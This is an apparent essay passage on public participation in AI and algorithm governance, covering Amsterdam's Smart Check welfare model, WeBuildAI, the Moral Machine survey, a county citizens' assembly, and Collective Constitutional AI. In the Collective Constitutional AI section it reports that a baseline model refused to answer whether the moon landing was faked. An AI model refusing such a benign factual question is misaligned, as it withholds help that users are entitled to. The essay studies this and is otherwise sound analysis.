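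More access can also make reviewers more dependent on the organisation they are supposed to check. Reviewers are captured when they come to serve that organisation's interests. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and holds only powers that the company can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against complete capture, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a more damaging report. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes one source of pressure but not the risk of losing access.

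Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that even fully independent assessors must rely heavily on personal judgement, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that others can challenge the assessors' verdicts and develop better standards. This is a strong argument against relying on a few trusted insiders, but publication can't entirely replace them, because some of the evidence could help attackers.

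Delaying a repair for review can also harm people. Suppose the benefits agency has a repair for its document reader that would spare 15 applicants a day from a needless investigation. If the repair has to wait for a committee that meets every three months, it could be delayed by 60 working days, and 900 people would be needlessly investigated in the meantime. The agency could avoid this by letting developers make urgent repairs immediately and having the committee review them afterwards, while new uses of the software could still wait for the committee's review.

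A veto is easier to justify on questions of law than on choices between lawful settings. If a lawyer finds that the agency has no legal power to average incomes, the agency should not be able to proceed until a court rules that it has that power or a new law grants it. But an ethics committee that could block one of two lawful settings would be imposing its own values on people who never chose its members. For such choices, publishing the committee's reasons and adding a short delay would give elected officials time to consider those reasons and decide.

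Experts may also overlook what matters to the people a system affects. The West Midlands panel has itself recommended giving communities more ways to help design and evaluate police technology. In Amsterdam, experts approved Smart Check, software for selecting welfare applications to investigate, but a council representing welfare recipients opposed it.

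## Including the people affected by a decision system

People who live on benefits know things that a benefits agency's developers and expert reviewers may not, such as which questions on the form confuse applicants. They also bear most of the harm when the software is wrong. An agency can involve them in many ways, from publishing a description of the software to letting them decide whether to build it. People call all of these "participation", and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory AI lacks shared principles.

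### Arnstein's ladder

The usual way to tell these practices apart comes from "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), by the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein. She was writing about city planning and anti-poverty programmes, and ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to win people over or "cure" them of their complaints. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can receive information and give their views, but officials can still ignore them. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give people some or all of the power to decide.

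A shorter scale of four steps is enough for decision software. The important question at each step is what participants can change. They might change a feature (a piece of information the software uses, such as an applicant's age), the objective (what the software tries to achieve and which errors it treats as worse), or the choice to build the software at all.

| Step | At the benefits agency | What recipients can change |
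|---|---|---|
| Informing | The agency publishes a description of the software | Nothing directly |
| Consulting | It presents its plan to a panel of recipients and asks for advice | Whatever the agency agrees to change |
| Designing together | Recipients and developers choose the features and weigh the errors | Features, and often the objective |
| Sharing the decision | The agency needs the recipients' agreement to go ahead | All three, if the agreement covers the whole project |

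An agency could give recipients a binding vote on whether the software uses their age, but no say in whether it should score them at all. Bondre, drawing on Arnstein, describes a common version of this problem, in which developers settle the main questions themselves and then ask communities about predetermined options.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, software for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account. When the city began designing the software in 2019, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

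The city wanted software to do the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

Smart Check could not refuse an application. According to *Researchworthiness*, its public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

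The final model used 15 features, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the software could learn to do the same. The old cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

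### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Four measures of the first version give different impressions of whom it treated worse:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
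| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third measure across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear the same share of them. It rejected the second measure because it thought that one was mainly about efficiency.

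The third measure has a drawback, because it divides the number of wrong flags by the size of the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigating. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, it would have met the city's definition, but it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. The applicants had at least as good a claim as the developers to a say in whether that was acceptable.

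### What the Participation Council advised

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, thought the project's problems were unfixable.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, also opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. Many members would have remembered the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the council wanted to know whether the software would help or harm her. The members were still opposed after two more meetings.

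In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three concerns. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

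| Advice or objection | What it would change | The city's response |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses too many variables | Features | Used fewer |
| Using age is discriminatory | Features | Removed age |
| Processing this much personal data is disproportionate | Features, and the choice to build | Took more care to show responsible use, but continued |
| Stop the project | The choice to build | Continued |

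So the council could change features of Smart Check but not the decision to build it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. This may be true, but it does not answer the objection that the project was disproportionate.

Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's advice and just before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. On the four-step scale, the city had consulted welfare recipients but only informed elected politicians.

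### Bias in one direction, then the other

The city first tested the model in May 2022 on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

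The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and errors in the training data, so the retrained model was less likely to learn that link, even though nationality was not one of its features.

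In tests, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

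The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. By the journalists' account, the software flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the software now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

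Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra flags came from setting the threshold too low, which the city could easily have corrected. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of the women. A difference that large would appear about one time in seven even if the software treated men and women alike.

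The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the software appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The software had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Neither account shows that the software was free of discrimination, which was the city's condition for continuing.

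In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had asked for the same outcome 20 months before the alderman's decision. Its advice seems to have had little direct effect on that decision, which followed from the pilot's results. But if the city had taken the advice in 2022, it would have saved much of the money and nobody would have been flagged in the pilot.

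### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

Ending Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers. When the city tested its first model, it also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the city's choice "a bit like no decision" because it restored a process that the city knew to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

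Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, the paperwork and the city's distrust of recipients. IJmker suggested that the money could be spent on staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested software to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

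The evidence does not show which process was fairer, because the software in the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. An advantage of software is that developers can test it before it affects anyone. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building software to replace them. But the city's one attempt to correct a bias it had measured failed when tried on new applicants. Even a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would not answer the council's objection to using so much personal data for that purpose.

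In a later letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman conceded that the city cannot fully prevent bias because everyone has some. A second employee already checked every decision on an application. The letter announced a pilot that would add random checks to the checks staff already make when something looks suspicious. The city hoped this would show whether bias plays a part.

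### Stakeholders who built their own models: WeBuildAI

In Pittsburgh, people affected by an algorithm helped to set its objective. Volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers chose where each donation went, sometimes handling more than 100 a day. They often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

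A charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients for donations, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) therefore asked 23 people to build models of their own priorities over a year. Three were charity staff, eight worked for recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six represented donors.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. The resulting model scores an organisation as

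score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + … + (weight 8 × factor 8)

The model for a participant who dislikes long drives would give travel time a strongly negative weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the fifteen people who completed every session and compared the two models, ten preferred the one the software had learned from their answers.

The method used to build a model affected the priorities people expressed. One staff member thought about daily operations and favoured short journeys when she compared pairs of organisations, but favoured poor areas when she wrote rules. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rules because he thought a policy should follow from principles, although the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned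 model predicted 90%. So whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result, even when people build their own models.

### Combining the models with a Borda count

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available organisations, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

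Suppose there are five voters and three food pantries. Three voters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pantry | Points from three voters | Points from two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6, although most voters put A first. The Borda count awards points for second places, so it tends to favour an option everybody finds acceptable over one that a majority loves and the rest dislike. That suits a charity that depends on the goodwill of all its stakeholders, though the three voters who preferred A might disagree.

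The result can also depend on an option that has no chance of winning. If pantry C closes for the day, a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0, and A beats B by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Whoever decides which options are listed can therefore affect which one wins.

Participants wanted some groups to have more votes than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' proposals and gave 46% of the voting power to charity staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The three staff members each had about 15 of every 100 votes, while each participant from a recipient organisation had three. Most participants thought staff deserved the largest share because they knew the whole operation. With that share, the charity, whose habits had caused the uneven distribution, kept the most influence over the new one.

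The algorithm would show a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organisations and how each group of stakeholders ranked them, but the dispatcher would still make the choice. Participants liked this, partly because a dispatcher might have information the algorithm lacked, such as which pantry makes peach pies.

### What the evaluation found

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its top choices with what dispatchers had done.

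| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations that went to the half of organisations receiving least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area receiving a donation | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the comparison, the algorithm would have shared food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. But it had not yet directed any real donations, and dispatchers might have overruled it. The comparison also cannot show that participation caused the improvement. A developer might have done as well by writing a rule that favoured poor areas, short journeys and organisations that had waited longest. To find out, the researchers would have had to test the participants' algorithm against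 one that experts designed alone.

Participation had clearer effects on the people involved. Staff discovered that they disagreed about priorities, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than staff had assumed. All the participants said including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, often because they had seen how hard the choices were. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

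Researchers have since extended the idea to AI systems that combine components from many contributors. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the contributed models could vote by Borda count. It acknowledges, however, that contributors did not govern the systems, because the researchers assembled and ran them.

### Participation-washing

An organisation can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving participants much power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing" and warn that involving people can also be a way to exploit them. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often without knowing it or being paid, as when someone trains an image classifier by proving to a website that they are human.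 In participation as consultation, experts ask people for their views during a short project and may then ignore what they hear. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership meant to address the causes of harm.

The city consulted recipients about Smart Check, but the project partly deserves the criticism. The city had chosen its purpose before asking recipients, and continued after they told it to stop. The project's entry in the Algorithm Register listed the software's advantages and the impact assessments, but not the Participation Council's opposition. After the project ended, the entry still included the claim that the model could judge applications better than staff.

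However, the city removed features that the council had objected to, so the consultation was not just for show. The city also reports openly on its research site that the council wanted the project stopped. There it credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the software's development, which is fair as long as readers also learn that the citizens opposed the result.

WeBuildAI gave participants more power, because their models became part of the algorithm. Participants did not choose whether to build it, and the researchers selected the eight factors, drawing on earlier interviews with stakeholders. The main weakness was that the people who eat the food, who had the most at stake, did not take part. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues describe real obstacles to including them. The charity had no contact details for these people, and they often did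 not know where the food came from.

Participants' greater trust in the algorithm does not refute the charge of participation-washing, because a process that made people feel heard but changed nothing might also increase trust. Better evidence would be a decision that came out differently because of what participants wanted. The removal of age from Smart Check meets that standard. The rankings in WeBuildAI also meet it, at least in simulation.

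### Payment, representation and fatigue

Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying them. WeBuildAI paid participants $10 an hour. The main sessions took four or five hours in total, so attending them all earned someone about $40 or $50, which is little for helping to design a charity's central policy. A benefits agency that pays recipients for their advice would also have to make sure the payment doesn't reduce their benefits.

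Sloane and colleagues' broad definition of participation would include the people investigated in the 3,400 old Amsterdam cases used to train Smart Check, even though they did not volunteer to be investigated.

People with free time are more likely to take part, and they may differ from the people the system affects. WeBuildAI recruited most of its participants by email, and all but one were white. Nor could 15 council members represent Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. A panel that small cannot establish what share of recipients would accept more investigations in return for fewer missed errors, which calls for a survey or a large public vote. But a single recipient can point out that a form confuses newcomers, and an objection that software violates people's rights is no weaker for coming from only 15 people.

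Some organisations ask professionals to speak for the public. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system, ombudsmen and civil society groups took that role because they protect citizens from harm by public services. They see patterns across many complaints that an individual recipient cannot, but they may hear little from people who never complain. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, interviewers instead went to parks and community centres to talk to residents who would not have volunteered.

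Participation can also be hard to sustain. Eight of the 23 WeBuildAI participants left after the first few sessions because their jobs or schedules had changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results causes "participation fatigue", and Amsterdam's Participation Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after six months. Inviting its members to more meetings would not have helped, because they had already given their answer. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, counts heeding people's refusal as a form of participation.

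An agency can take a refusal by a panel of recipients seriously without giving the panel a veto. It could promise in advance that if the panel advises against a project, elected politicians will vote on whether to continue. Under that rule, Amsterdam's city council would have debated Smart Check in the spring of 2022, a year before its members learned the project existed.

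## Asking the public to set rules for AI systems

Amsterdam's council of 15 welfare recipients could object to Smart Check but could not tell the city what everyone else wanted. Some organisations have therefore asked the public directly, which is the first task in Rahwan's plan for society-in-the-loop. They have mostly used three methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
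| Mass survey | Quick answers from many people to questions researchers wrote | The share of people who prefer each option |
| Citizens' panel | Evidence and days of discussion among a few dozen people chosen by lot | Written recommendations |
| Statement platform | Short statements that participants write and vote on | A ranked list of statements |

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether people would accept 20 more missed errors to spare 72 people a needless investigation. A survey would measure how many say yes on first reading. Members of a panel could hear from caseworkers and people whose payments had stopped before answering. Someone on a platform might propose an option the agency had not offered, such as fixing the confusing form first.

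### The Moral Machine

The best-known mass survey, *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, is about driverless cars. It analysed 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made in an online game. In each dilemma, a car could not avoid a fatal crash, and the player decided which of two groups would die by choosing whether the car stayed on course or swerved. The game varied nine factors across the dilemmas, including the groups' size, age, sex and social status, so that the researchers could estimate how much each one affected players' choices.

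Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young roughly three times out of four.

The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (mainly Latin America, along with France). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A carmaker that programmed the worldwide average into every car would apply a rule that players in many countries did not share.

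The players chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. About 490,000 of them answered questions about themselves. The researchers examined six characteristics, such as age and income, and none reversed any of the nine preferences. This makes it less likely that the skewed sample produced the main results, but it doesn't show what people who never visited the site think. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

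They also point out that the public's preference for sparing children conflicts with German guidelines from 2017, which prohibit cars from choosing between people by age or other personal features. They think a government may overrule the public on this, but should be ready to explain its decision when a car kills a child.

### Intuitions and considered judgements

A popular preference can be a bad basis for a rule. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, give the example of people who would save members of their own ethnic group first. No self-driving car should follow that preference, however many people hold it. People's answers to dilemmas about whom to save can also change with their mood or the wording of the question.

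The philosopher John Rawls wanted ethical reasoning to start from considered judgements, which impartial people make when they know the facts and have tried to overcome their prejudices. Few survey respondents come close to meeting that standard. They also may not want to live with the rules they choose. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine team, 76% of participants said self-driving cars should save the most lives, but participants would rather buy one that protected its passengers.

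Savulescu and colleagues nevertheless argue that policymakers should not ignore such surveys. Ethical theories disagree about these cases and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who may be unusual people. Savulescu and colleagues propose that researchers first screen out answers that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative group. Policymakers, ethicists and members of the public would then compare the remaining answers with several ethical theories.

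The preference for saving more lives does well at the second step. Utilitarians support it because it preserves more well-being, and contractualists support it because people would choose it if they did not know which group they would be in. None of the main theories supports the preference for saving women over men. The theories disagree about whether to favor the young. Utilitarians usually would, because the young have more life ahead of them, but the Kantian principle behind the German guidelines forbids comparing lives in this way.

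The procedure has no rule for settling such a conflict. A later account, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is unclear when to revise the intuition and when to revise the theory. Whoever conducts the second step therefore has a lot of discretion.

Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine answers are fairly close to considered judgements, partly because people who saw only pictures answered much like those who read descriptions. This similarity is good evidence against one kind of framing effect. But hasty reactions can also be consistent, so it is weak evidence that players had thought the dilemmas through.

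### The Snohomish County assembly

A citizens' assembly gives people time to think. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State convened one on how its government should use AI, after journalists reported that officials in local cities had used ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy.

The organisers of Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI posted 15,000 invitations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers to reach people who might not have a permanent address. From the replies, they selected a group that resembled the county's population. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. If 11 people dropped out, the group may have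 resembled the county less closely than intended. Members received $500 and childcare for about 40 hours of work over three weekends.

Members questioned university researchers, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised that the county had adopted so many tools without consulting residents.

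No county employees spoke, because the county's executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to hear from the people whose work they were writing rules for, and Nate Nehring, a councillor who had sponsored the project, agreed with them. The assembly could have held a question-and-answer session with staff and remained independent. Without one, members had to guess how staff used the tools.

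On the last day the members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Thirty-five did, including these:

- humans should always make the final decisions;
- staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails;
- residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks;
- the county should create an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

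A proposal that AI should assist employees but not replace whole departments received 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than the threshold required. The final report listed it among proposals with "broad support", so the council could still consider it.

The council had promised beforehand to receive the recommendations and respond to them, and the assembly was due to present its report on 8 July 2026. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reported that Councillor Jared Mead expected that the council would not be able to adopt everything, but said he would be disappointed if it simply filed the report away. The promise gives members more than most consultations do, because the council would break it by not responding, but it does not oblige the council to adopt any of the recommendations.

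Public bodies in the Liverpool City Region went further and signed a charter written by residents. LCR Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) contains 11 principles from an assembly of 59 people. The signatories include the National Health Service and an office of the regional authority, according to the cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter*, which also quotes a local politician who said the region had begun using the charter. However, the charter does not override anyone's legal responsibilities, and its central request, for human integrity and dignity, is hard to check, much harder than whether Snohomish staff disclose their use of AI in emails.

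### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a statement platform to write rules for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, an AI model compares two possible responses and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to produce responses like the chosen ones. Changing the list should therefore change how the trained model responds.

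For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because of limits in the recruitment company's data. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had struggled with the task.

The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

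The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. They ranked the rest by how well each did across groups with different opinions, and kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

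Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but they set the cut-off at 95 for a technical reason. They wanted a list about as long as Anthropic's so that the existing training method was likely to work.

### Group-aware consensus

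The ranking used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, then multiplies the estimates together:

consensus = product, over all groups, of (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one-half when nobody in a group has voted and stop the first few votes from pushing it to an extreme. A single "agree" vote gives an estimate of two-thirds instead of 100%.

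Suppose group A casts 898 votes on each of two statements and group B casts 98.

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall vote | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 809 (810/900 = 0.90) | 9 (10/100 = 0.10) | 82% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Statement 2 | 629 (630/900 = 0.70) | 69 (70/100 = 0.70) | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Statement 1 wins the overall vote easily, but statement 2 wins on consensus because both groups support it. Like the Borda count, the consensus measure favours broadly acceptable options.

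*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is still a kind of majority rule. The high support required from both of the two opinion groups partly answers this objection. A statement's score was the product of its support in each group, and the lowest score that got into the constitution was about 0.72. A statement therefore needed roughly 72% support in one group even if the other was unanimous, or 85% in each if both supported it equally.

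But the measure protects only people who vote alike on many statements. Suppose deaf people make up 5% of each group, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes comfortably.

A small group can also block a statement but can't pass one by itself. If 95% of group B wanted a protection that only 30% of group A supported, the statement proposing it would score about 0.29 and fail. A prejudiced group could also block a rule against discrimination. Because divisive statements drop out, the constitution may contain no guidance on the questions people disagree about most, which leaves those questions to the developer or the model.

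The result also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on a single division. They also show that multiplying the groups' agreement rates can reward uneven support. If 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members, the score is 0.36 when 60% of each group agrees. It rises to 0.43 when everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 43% of the larger group does. Blair and colleagues propose splitting participants by their votes on each statement in turn and averaging the results. In their tests, this method was less sensitive to missing votes, which matters because most participants see only a fraction of the statements.

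### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. It described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference should come from the principles. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were.

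The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A public that wants an impartial chatbot may therefore get one whose answers match public opinion less closely. The public model was more willing to discuss factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

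These were research models, but Anthropic later added one principle from this project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models, according to the company's 2024 documentation. That constitution contains dozens of principles.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All the participants could read English.

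The participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

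The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with people.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach missed.

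OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. By OpenAI's account, then, public input changed the written rules for deployed models, but the study did not measure whether the models then behaved differently. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override others.

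In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI has since described collective alignment as one way it is investing in public feedback. This commits OpenAI to the method, but does not show that a later round has changed any rules.

### Who takes part and who writes the question

More participants do not necessarily make a group more representative. Millions of people played the Moral Machine, but there was no control over who took part. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants who resembled the US population in several respects, but it screened out people who knew little about AI, who may still have to deal with AI when they apply for a benefit. In an assembly of 29, a minority that makes up 3% of the population would have about one seat on average, and one person cannot represent the range of views within that minority.

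Combining a survey with a citizens' assembly can help because the survey can show how common a view is, and the assembly can explore whether people still hold it after hearing the evidence. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a Swiss project that used both a survey of 734 residents and an assembly of 40 people chosen by lot.

Organisers also influence the answers by choosing the questions. The Moral Machine survey covered who should die in a crash, but not whether cities should allow driverless cars or how fast the cars should go. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its participants judged each response in isolation. Someone might prefer a more permissive answer to one political request without considering what would happen if millions of people used the same model for propaganda.

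When members raised the environmental effects of data centres, the Snohomish organisers kept bringing them back to the county's own use of AI. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to include these as an appendix. Limiting the topic was reasonable, because a county can act only on what it controls. But members could at least see the limit and challenge it, while survey respondents who think a question is wrong can usually only quit the survey.

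### From principles to behaviour

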